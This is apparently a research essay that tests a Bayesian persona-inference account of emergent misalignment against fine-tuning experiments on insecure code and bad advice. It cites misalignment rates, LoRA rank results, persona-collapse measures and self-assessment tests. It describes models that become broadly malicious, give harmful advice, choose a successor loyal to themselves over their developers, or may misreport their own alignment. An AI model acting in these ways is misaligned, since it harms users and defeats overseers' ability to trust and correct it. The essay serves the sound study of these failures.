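The Qwen2.5-14B study also tested whether an educational request reduces how much insecure code pushes the model toward misaligned answers in the first training step. For each of a set of unrelated questions, it calculated how much that step would raise the log-probability of a prepared misaligned answer relative to a prepared aligned one.

Insecure code pushed the model harder towards the misaligned answers than the same code with an educational request did, in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The difference was only about 7% of the push the two datasets shared. Most of that shared push probably has little to do with character, since ordinary harmless chat pushed in the misaligned direction more consistently than insecure code did. Data that kept the insecure code but scrambled its connection with the requests did so more consistently still. The measure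 is informative only for comparing datasets with the same replies but different requests.

An inoculation prompt that made the bad behaviour unsurprising also reduced the first step's push. A scrambled prompt of equal length had about a tenth of the effect, so the prompt's meaning mattered at this stage. The study did not test whether the advantage lasted to the end of training.

It did not last for the educational requests. After 375 steps, judges rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned in the copies trained on insecure code, and 4.5% to 8.0% in those trained on the educational version. If anything, this reverses the order Betley's team found in GPT-4o. The gradient was sensitive to intent, but in this model that did not lead to better behaviour.

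### The same amount of bad data in more subjects

Persona inference also predicts that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects would increase broad misalignment. A model that gives bad medical advice might have one bad habit, or it might be playing a generally bad character. Suppose that each bad habit has a prior probability of 1 in 100 and the bad character has one of 1 in 1,000. After bad advice in medicine alone, the habit is ten times as probable as the character. If habits explain bad advice in four subjects, the model must have four independent ones, which have a joint prior of 1 in 100 million. The character is then 100,000 times as probable as the four habits.

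The study compared a model trained on a mixture of data from all four subjects with a merger of four models, each trained on one subject's share of the same data. Training on the mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 units, against 116 for the merger. A mixture of harmless data on the same four subjects raised it by 115, so the bad data accounted for about 13 units of the mixture's increase. The effect is in the predicted direction, but its size is nothing like a shift in odds from 10 to 1 against the bad character to 100,000 to 1 in its favour.

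The result also depends on the measure. Aligned answers also became more probable, and subtracting the change in their log-probability puts the mixture below the merger on misalignment, though still above the harmless mixture. In judged answers, the rate of misalignment was 26.9% for four subjects and averaged 15.4% for single subjects, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.15). One pair, code and finance, reached 41.0%. The claim that variety makes bad data more harmful rests on the probabilities of prepared answers, and observed behaviour has not yet confirmed it.

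### An easier solution for the optimiser

Broad misalignment might arise without any inference about a speaker. Many changes to a network's weights would make it give bad medical advice, and training settles on one it can reach easily. If that change also affects answers about marriage and world government, the misbehaviour will spread beyond medicine.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared narrow and broad misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. They could train a model to misbehave only on the subject of its training data, but they had to add a penalty for changing its other answers. The broad solution, in which the model misbehaves on other subjects too, fitted the training data better than the narrow one and was more robust to small disturbances to the network. It also had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. In *What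 Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried a range of learning schedules in search of a narrower solution, but none clearly improved broad alignment while fitting the training data as well.

This explanation overlaps with persona inference, because ease of optimisation may be how a high prior is implemented in a network. If generally bad characters are as familiar from pretraining text as Evans argued, a direction that represents them would be well developed and easy for training to use. Soligo's finding about pretraining text is what we would expect if this were true.

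The two accounts predict different results when researchers keep the evidence fixed and change how the optimiser can respond to it. Drake and Eberstadt did this with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that limits each weight change to a small number of directions. That number is called the rank. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 examples of insecure code in every run.

| Type of fine-tuning | Misalignment rate |
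|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% |
| All weights free to change | 0.3% |

Exact inference from identical examples should give the same posterior in every row. The pattern makes sense if a tightly restricted update has to use an existing bad persona as a shortcut, while a less restricted one can learn insecure code separately. This explanation also needs qualifying, because bad medical advice still caused about 22% misalignment when all the weights could change, and two smaller Qwen models showed no peak at low ranks.

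The educational control does the reverse, keeping the replies fixed and changing what they imply about the speaker. Misalignment largely disappeared in GPT-4o, and this result favours the inference account. The optimiser account could also explain it, since an educational request already makes insecure code probable and a bad persona would therefore do little to improve the fit. The two accounts are then nearly the same, because an example that a good persona already predicts is also weak evidence for a bad one.

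When steering changes the persona during training, the training compensates. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a 7B model away from the misalignment direction while it learned bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Chen's team had done the opposite and prevented a trait by steering towards it during training. Training strengthens the bad persona less when steering already supplies it, much as with a "malicious" inoculation prompt, and more when steering suppresses it. Removing the subspace, as in the Qwen2.5-14B study, may work differently because training can't compensate within a subspace that is no longer there.

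### Collapse instead of selection

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* attributes some of the misbehaviour to personas becoming less distinct. This is compatible with fine-tuning also selecting a persona, so the question is how much of the misbehaviour each process explains.

Some of its measurements do not fit a simple change of character. When GPT-4o answered a moral questionnaire as various personas, it chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. In the final layer of Qwen3-235B, the effective number of dimensions along which the personas differ fell by 10.5%. It would have stayed the same if fine-tuning had merely moved every persona the same distance in a villainous direction. Most of the misaligned models also answered differently from the villains that the researchers tried. An original model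 playing a toxic character gave low ratings to care and fairness, whereas most insecure-code models, answering as themselves, gave high ratings to nearly everything.

The evidence that collapse causes misalignment is weaker. The stability of repeated answers fell by 75% on average after training on insecure code, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code. The secure training left GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as well aligned as before, so a model can lose much of its consistency without becoming misaligned. Averaged over all 94 layers, the loss of dimensions was also only about half a percentage point greater after insecure code than after secure code. In a separate set of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, narrow fine-tuning spread the personas over more dimensions, whether or not it caused misalignment.

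Preserved knowledge after fine-tuning rules out a generally broken model, but it is compatible with either selection of a persona or a more specific collapse of personas. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models (2026)* distinguishes emergent misalignment from failures caused by lost competence, because its fine-tuned models kept their general abilities while their conduct changed consistently across situations. The models in the collapse study also showed no detectable loss on a broad test of knowledge. Consistent conduct is better evidence for selection, because blurred characters should make a model erratic.

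### One direction or several

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found that different kinds of bad data can move a model in different directions, which makes both selection and an easy general solution harder to defend. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions produced by bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (cosine 0.77), but those produced by bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (cosine −0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered it to 1.3%.

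This result seems to conflict with the Qwen2.5-14B study, in which code shared the persona subspace with the other subjects. But that study examined how a model represents reckless and cautious speakers before any fine-tuning, while this one measured where fine-tuning had moved each model. A model could have a shared representation even if training on insecure code also changes much else.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* explains the spread of evil answers by how similar a prompt is to the training prompts, rather than by a change in the model's character. It measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from the centre of the training prompts in the original model's activations. After fine-tuning, nearer prompts tended to draw more evil answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness. Models that had only been told to be evil showed no consistent pattern,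 so the paper rejects the idea that fine-tuning switches the model to a general evil persona.

That conclusion holds against a persona with the same weight on every prompt, but it is weaker against one whose weight depends on the prompt, the kind already needed to explain the experiments with cues. If the bad persona is of this kind, training would raise its weight most on prompts like the training data, and a prompt's distance from that data would predict the increase. But distance alone doesn't explain why the answers are *malicious*, or why bad data has an effect that good data on the same subject lacks.

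### A movable persona and Bayes' rule

Fine-tuning could shift a model along the same pre-existing persona direction every time without weighing evidence by Bayes' rule, because any procedure that made bad answers more probable could cause that shift. To count as Bayesian, the size of the shift would have to match the likelihood ratio of each example.

Researchers could estimate that ratio by comparing how probable a training reply is after a description of a reckless speaker with how probable it is after a description of a cautious one. They could then train on examples with different ratios and measure how far each moves the model along the persona direction. The experiments described here show that the direction affects behaviour, but they did not measure it against these ratios. Bigelow's work comes closest, since moderate steering acted like adding a constant to a persona's log odds,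 but it involved prompts rather than fine-tuning.

The first-step experiment shows that current measurements are far from such a test. In the earlier worked example, an explicit request for insecure code reduced the calculated push towards the openly bad persona by more than 99%. In Qwen2.5-14B, an educational request changed the measured overall push towards misaligned answers by about 7%. The two figures are compatible because the measured push includes everything that the training step changes, while the calculated push includes only the persona weights. Until someone separates the change in persona weights from the other changes, the experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect but doesn't establish its size.

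## Does the account predict how often models misbehave?

Predicting a misalignment rate from the inference account takes a prior for each persona, the probability of the training replies under each persona, and each persona's chance of giving a misaligned answer to the test questions. Bayes' rule turns the first two into posterior weights, w′ₖ. If mₖ is persona k's chance of a misaligned answer on the test, the predicted rate is

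R = Σₖ w′ₖ mₖ

None of the experiments described so far measured all these quantities for one model, so this calculation uses the invented figures from the three-persona example. Each insecure reply multiplies the odds of the openly bad persona over the genuine one by 800. After 6,000 independent replies, the odds would have more than 17,000 digits. The model should then act like the openly bad persona and give misaligned answers 80% of the time. GPT-4o's actual rate was about 20% on the eight selected questions and about 6% on the 48 written in advance.

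### Rates across models and datasets

Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code have misbehaved at very different rates. Drake and Eberstadt cite published figures of about 20% for GPT-4o, about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and 4.7% for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. In their own runs that updated all the weights, bad medical advice caused roughly seventy times as much misalignment as insecure code.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers calculate the rate. Betley's team divided the number of misaligned answers by the number of coherent ones, whereas Drake and Eberstadt divided by the number of all answers. When they repeated Betley's recipe for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the first method gave 6.6% and the second 4.8%. The format of the test prompts also affected the rate, which in one comparison was 4.8% with plain text and 2.1% with the model's usual chat format.

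*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* removed much of this variation by fine-tuning eight open models on thirteen datasets with a single procedure. Averaged over the models, the misalignment rate on Betley's eight questions was 0% after training on insecure code and 18% after training on incorrect financial advice. The models also differed widely on a broader measure of eight kinds of misbehaviour, where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B averaged 0.001, and the scores had no clear relation to model size.

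Part of that gap comes from things other than character. Ministral lost almost seven percentage points of general capability, which may have lowered some of its scores. In Qwen3.8-27B, the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism in only 16 of 64 layers, so the fine-tuning may have had little influence on the model.

The inference account can accommodate these differences because each model may have its own priors and likelihoods. But unless someone measures those priors and likelihoods beforehand, the account fits a misbehavior rate of 0% as easily as one of 50%.

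### Working backwards from a 20% rate

We can also start from a measured rate and ask how much evidence it implies. Suppose only the genuine and openly bad personas exist, with their original odds of 90 to 1 in favour of the genuine one. If w is the weight of the openly bad persona after training, a 20% misalignment rate requires

0.8w + 0.001(1 − w) = 0.20

This gives a w of about 25%, so the odds of the openly bad persona have risen thirtyfold, from 1:90 to about 1:3. One independent bad example would have raised them 800-fold. In natural logarithms, the measured shift is 3.4 and the shift from one independent example would be 6.7, so the 6,000 examples together had about half the effect of one independent example.

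The table repeats the calculation for other published rates.

| Model and training data | Misalignment rate | Weight of the openly bad persona | Shift in odds | Equivalent independent examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, insecure code | 4.7% | 6% | 5-fold | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code | 20% | 25% | 30-fold | 0.51 |
| OLMo 3 7B, bad career advice | 45% | 56% | 115-fold | 0.71 |
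| GPT-4.1, insecure code | 50% | 62% | 150-fold | 0.75 |

The misbehavior rates differ by a factor of ten, but the implied evidence differs only by a factor of three and is always less than one example's worth.

The invented prior of 1% is probably too high, because it implies a misalignment rate of about 1% before fine-tuning, and the original GPT-4o's rate was 0%. A lower prior changes the result surprisingly little. If the openly bad persona has a prior of one in 100,000, the 20% rate corresponds to 1.6 examples. If the prior is one in ten trillion, the lowest weight Wolf's team estimated for Llama 2, the rate corresponds to 4.3 examples.

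The likelihood ratio matters more. If all 6,000 replies count as independent evidence, each can favour the openly bad persona by only about 1.0006 to 1. Each reply would then be almost no evidence about character, because a well-meaning assistant would have to write unrequested insecure code almost as often as a saboteur.

### Possible repairs and how to test them

The obvious fix, discounting the examples because they resemble one another, cannot lower the predicted rate enough in the running example. Even if the 6,000 replies were so alike that they counted as one, the odds would rise to about 9 to 1 in favour of the openly bad persona, and the predicted rate would be 72%. Letting evidence grow less than proportionally with the number of examples, as it does in prompts, has the same problem, because the first example still counts in full. The discount works only if the bad persona is also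 assumed to be rarer at the start. With prior odds of about 1 to 2,400, one example's worth of evidence would produce a 20% rate.

If all the examples on one subject amount to a single piece of evidence, as this repair assumes, a handful should have as much effect as thousands, and each new subject should add another piece of evidence. With OLMo 3 7B, however, 295 random examples of bad career advice had a far larger effect than 59, although the length of training may explain some of that difference.

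Varying the subject matter is a cleaner test. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports rates of 26.9% for four subjects and 15.4% on average for one. If each subject provided independent evidence as strong as the 15.4% rate implies, the rate for four would have been close to 80%. The measured increase is equivalent to the evidence from about a tenth of an example, and it could be due to chance. Similarity between examples within a subject therefore can't be the main reason that the evidence has so little effect.

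The ordinary assistant might instead learn to write insecure code, so that further examples of it stop being evidence against that persona. This would limit the shift in odds without any assumption about similarity. But misalignment appeared late in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, which counts against this explanation.

Another possibility is that the selected persona misbehaves only some of the time. Even if one persona had all the weight, the model could misbehave 20% of the time because that persona does. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* gives a rough measure of how bad an openly evil character is in everyday conversation. Across 2,000 real user prompts, four original models instructed to be evil averaged 50 out of 100 for evilness. Copies fine-tuned on insecure code averaged 28. If the original models would score about zero without the instruction, and if fine-tuning selects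 the same character, that character's weight is about 55%. Accounting for how the bad persona behaves therefore narrows the gap between the literal prediction and the measurements, but does not close it.

A better test is whether answers within one conversation agree. Suppose a model gives misaligned answers 20% of the time. If this is because it plays an openly bad persona in 25% of conversations, and only that persona gives misaligned answers, about 80% of the time, then a second answer should be misaligned about 80% of the time when the first one was. Both answers would be misaligned in 16% of conversations. If the model instead has a single persona that misbehaves at random, the second answer should still be misaligned only 20% of the time, and both would be misaligned in 4% of conversations. The two questions should concern unrelated subjects, because the first answer stays in the model's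 context and the model might otherwise just repeat its content.

Separate conversations cannot show whether a model that gives misaligned answers 20% of the time mixes two characters or has one erratic one. Either way, ten fresh attempts at a question would produce at least one misaligned answer 89% of the time. A single answer cannot distinguish the two either, because both kinds of model should give mostly ordinary answers. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* gives one such answer. It describes training a new copy of the insecure-code model and asking what it would do as ruler of the world, to which the model replied that it would make kindness mandatory.

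The remaining way to repair the account is to suppose that ordinary questions restore the ordinary assistant. The fine-tuned model may assign the bad persona a probability near one on prompts that resemble its training data, and a much lower probability on other prompts. If so, it should misbehave more often on prompts closer to the training data. This prediction has held up, both in tests that used coding cues and in tests that measured distance from the training prompts.

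But context alone cannot reconcile the literal calculation with a misbehavior rate of 20%. Training would have added about 40,000 to the log odds, so the context would have to subtract almost exactly the same amount. Context can explain why the rate varies between prompts only if something else has already made the evidence from training small.

Misbehavior rates also vary with meaningless changes to the prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* appended one or a few random tokens to Betley's eight questions, in 200 variations, and sampled 30 answers to each. Average evilness scores for the same question spanned a range 51 to 74 points wide, depending on the model. Chance would produce some of that spread, but a direction fitted to the original model's activations predicted part of it. Random tokens should carry almost no information about who is speaking, so a theory of persona weights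 needs a further explanation for this sensitivity.

### Testing the prior

If pretraining sets the priors, changing the discussion of AI in the pretraining data should change how easily a model becomes misaligned. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained one on ordinary text, one on text with most discussion of AI removed, and two on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's.

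The documents changed the models' behaviour before any harmful fine-tuning. The researchers asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to make a successor loyal to the developers or to the model itself. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on positive documents. A gap remained after standard assistant training, with figures of 34% and 9% when the prompt described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

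Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned all four models on bad medical, financial and sports advice. Every model became broadly misaligned after training on any of the three datasets, and no pretraining condition was consistently better than the others. One model with positive pretraining, fine-tuned on risky financial advice, recommended that a world ruler impose absolute censorship.

This result is hard to reconcile with the account. If harmful examples provide overwhelming evidence, the prior should hardly matter, as the experiment found, but the misalignment rate should then be close to the openly bad persona's own rate. If the examples provide only the small amount of evidence implied by measured rates, the prior should matter a lot. The odds at 34% are about five times the odds at 9%, and reducing the openly bad persona's prior odds fivefold would lower a 20% misalignment rate to about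 5%.

The account could still be right if the documents changed the wrong prior. They concerned AIs that seek power or deceive their developers, whereas bad medical advice may select something like a reckless human adviser. Similarly, Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human-written texts about villains did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and responses derived from the same texts did. The inference account can explain this difference well, because a villainous reply from the assistant is evidence about the assistant, while a story about a villain is evidence only that villains exist. However, the closer match between the training pairs and the test format might also explain it.

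The number of relevant stories is a poor guide to the prior. Training on documents about misaligned AIs raised the rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 51%, measured before assistant training. After assistant training, however, the model trained on those documents chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice's team suggests that later training may target bad behaviour more easily if the model has learned about it early.

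Zhang and colleagues compared pretrained and fine-tuned models question by question. If harmful fine-tuning revives characters from the pretrained model, the fine-tuned model should tend to do badly on the same questions as the pretrained one. On two large sets of questions, the average correlation between the two models' harmlessness scores was only about 0.30, so the pretrained score accounted for about 9% of the variation in the fine-tuned score. The correlation was statistically significant for most of the fine-tuned models, which suggests that the pretrained model has some influence, but its behaviour is far from enough to determine which questions get misaligned answers.

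### Whether the misaligned model has one character

A persona is supposed to be consistent across subjects and tasks, so if fine-tuning makes a malicious character more probable, the model's harmful answers and its descriptions of itself should change together. They did in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). On a scale where 0 is fully aligned and 1 is fully misaligned, the original models rated themselves at 0.04 on average. After training on incorrect trivia answers, they rated themselves at 0.67.

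Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that the link depends on the training data. They fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-32B on each of six harmful datasets, then asked each copy 150 times whether it resembled a description of an aligned AI or a misaligned one. They also asked each copy 350 questions designed to reveal harmful behaviour, ten times each, and counted the questions that drew at least one harmful answer.

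| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky financial, extreme sports and bad medical advice | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The two groups also differed in whether they recognised their own answers. When Weckauff and colleagues showed the financial-advice model one of its harmful answers next to an alternative, it picked its own 99% of the time. The insecure-code model picked its own harmful answers 14% of the time, but its harmless ones 97% of the time. An initial test on Llama 3.1 70B found a similar split.

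The account could still hold if a malicious character lied about being malicious. This is plausible for insecure code, where the training replies conceal their flaws, but less so for the other two datasets, because a character hiding bad aims would not give a harmful answer to more than 90% of the questions. The models trained on insecure code, security and law also rated themselves as somewhat misaligned when asked directly, with scores of 0.28 to 0.41 against 0.04 for the original. In a preliminary analysis of their activations, the directions for harmful behaviour and for self-assessment were nearly at right angles. These results fit a set of separate traits better than a single character whose weight determines everything.

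*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* provides a similar test by measuring eight kinds of misbehaviour. If two fixed personas explained all of a model's behaviour, one weight would determine its rates of deception, toxicity, flattery and so on. Two fine-tuned copies of that model with the same overall rate should therefore misbehave in the same ways. The study compared pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to Betley's questions at identical rates, though the two usually came from different original models. In 68% of the pairs, at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.20. Fine-tuning on insecure code increased discrimination by 0.18 on average, even though it produced no misaligned answers to Betley's questions.

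The comparison is not decisive, because different models may have different bad personas, but it does show that the standard rate often misses changes in deception and discrimination. This result and the loss of consistency that *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* found within each role suggest that the idea of a single openly bad persona is a convenient simplification.

### Predicting the direction and the ranking

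The inference account did not predict emergent misalignment before anyone observed it. Before publishing the result, Betley's team surveyed researchers who had not heard of it, and those researchers did not expect it. Soligo and colleagues describe the survey as pre-registered, meaning that Betley's team fixed its design in advance. According to *On Emergent Misalignment*, Evans cited the survey when people on Twitter called the result obvious. He also told 80,000 Hours that he knew of no theoretical model or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalisation.

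Nardo's essay already contained an argument from which someone could have derived the direction of the effect, but that argument was about conversations. The account therefore explains the original experiment only after the fact, and later experiments in which it could have failed are fairer tests. In those, it was a useful guide to direction, with some clear misses. It did well when researchers compared knowing errors with errors that a model had come to believe, and also when they added a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, at least in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. It did badly when positive pretraining gave no protection, and when an educational request didn't reduce misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B.

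Using the account to rank datasets by how much misalignment they cause requires a measure of how strongly each one favours a bad persona. The closest published measure is Drake and Eberstadt's estimate of how much a model's misalignment direction helps it fit the training replies. For insecure code and bad medical, financial and sports advice, ranking the datasets by this estimate gave the same order as ranking them by the misalignment they caused, though four items would match by chance one time in 24. The estimate also requires a fine-tuned model, so it can be made before the behavioural test but not before training.

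Chen's team proposed a check that needs no fine-tuning. As Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe it, researchers project the training data onto persona vectors and flag datasets that lie far in a bad direction. This is closer to a forecast, but a position along a vector is not a likelihood ratio. None of these studies predicted a misalignment rate by comparing the probability of each training reply under a good and a bad persona.

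The account correctly predicts that training on malicious answers causes more misalignment than training on answers that are merely wrong. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, researchers trained copies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on answers to the same user questions about health, careers and cars. Some copies were trained on answers from a model playing an evil character, and others on incorrect advice. The evil answers caused much more misalignment.

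Incorrect advice had almost no effect in the evil-character study, but other studies found high rates of misalignment after training on the same kind of data, including 45% for career advice in OLMo. Scoring may explain the difference. The evil-character study counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed clear intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or plainly unethical acts. Bad advice may therefore make a model reckless more often than malicious, and the running example combines both traits in one persona.

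A ranking of datasets by content can also be wrong because of their format. In the rewritten datasets of *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, the programming versions caused 52.5% less misalignment on average than the conversational ones. Predicting such a drop would require calculating the likelihoods for each format before seeing the result.

It is sometimes unclear even which of two datasets causes more misbehavior. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* found that 21% of dataset pairs ranked in opposite orders on Betley's questions and on its own broader measure. For example, incorrect financial advice scored slightly higher than flattering answers on Betley's questions, but flattery caused more than twice as large a change on the broader measure.

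Researchers have had more success predicting which questions will draw bad answers. Zhang and colleagues recorded a model's activations on each test question before harmful fine-tuning and used a regression to predict the alignment score afterwards. They report that the predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores, and that the typical error was 3 to 7.5 points smaller than it would be from guessing the average score every time. However, they fitted the regression to the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so it can predict which new questions will draw bad answers from that model, but not how misaligned an untested dataset will make it.

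The strong correlation between distance and evilness overstates how well one could predict the score for a single prompt, because it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the best-performing layer in each model. Neither method uses personas, but both show that bad behaviour spreads in an orderly way, which any successful explanation must account for.

### Predicting the level

The best numerical predictions of how often a model misbehaves start from its measured rate on the training subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* fitted straight lines to results from four models, then used them to predict a fifth model's rates on other subjects. The median share of variation explained was 67% for unsafe advice and 94% for sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). Some models departed from the common pattern. With training on extreme sports, for example, unsafe medical advice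 increased much more slowly in OLMo 3 7B than in the other models.

To make these predictions, researchers need data from earlier fine-tuning runs for each pair of subjects, and they must train the new model and measure its behaviour on one subject. The predictions estimate how far a known amount of misbehaviour will spread, whereas the inference account is supposed to predict the amount itself. It cannot yet do so, because the literal version predicts far too much misalignment and the repaired versions have enough adjustable quantities to fit almost any rate.

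The sycophancy results do match a simple version of the account. Sycophancy rates on other subjects were nearly equal to the rate on the training subject, whichever layers the researchers trained. We would expect this if fine-tuning raised the weight of a single flattering persona that behaves the same way on every subject.

Unsafe advice spreads less evenly, and the relation between the rates on different subjects could show why. If a model mixes two fixed personas with the same weights on every prompt, the raw rates on two subjects should lie on a straight line as the weights change. Suppose the bad persona gives unsafe answers to 99% of medical questions and 40% of questions about home repairs, and the genuine persona gives almost none. A model that is unsafe on half of the medical questions should then be unsafe on about 20% of the repair questions. If the relation is instead a straight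 line on the bell-curve scale, with the same endpoint and a slope of 0.6, the model should be unsafe on only 5% of the repair questions.

The second shape would make sense if training made the model more reckless in general and each question required a different level of recklessness to produce an unsafe answer. Researchers could test which shape fits better using runs stopped at different stages of training. If the raw rates lie on a straight line, the model is probably mixing a small number of fixed characters. If the bell-curve line fits better, it is more likely that one character is gradually becoming more reckless, or that the weights of the personas differ from prompt to prompt.
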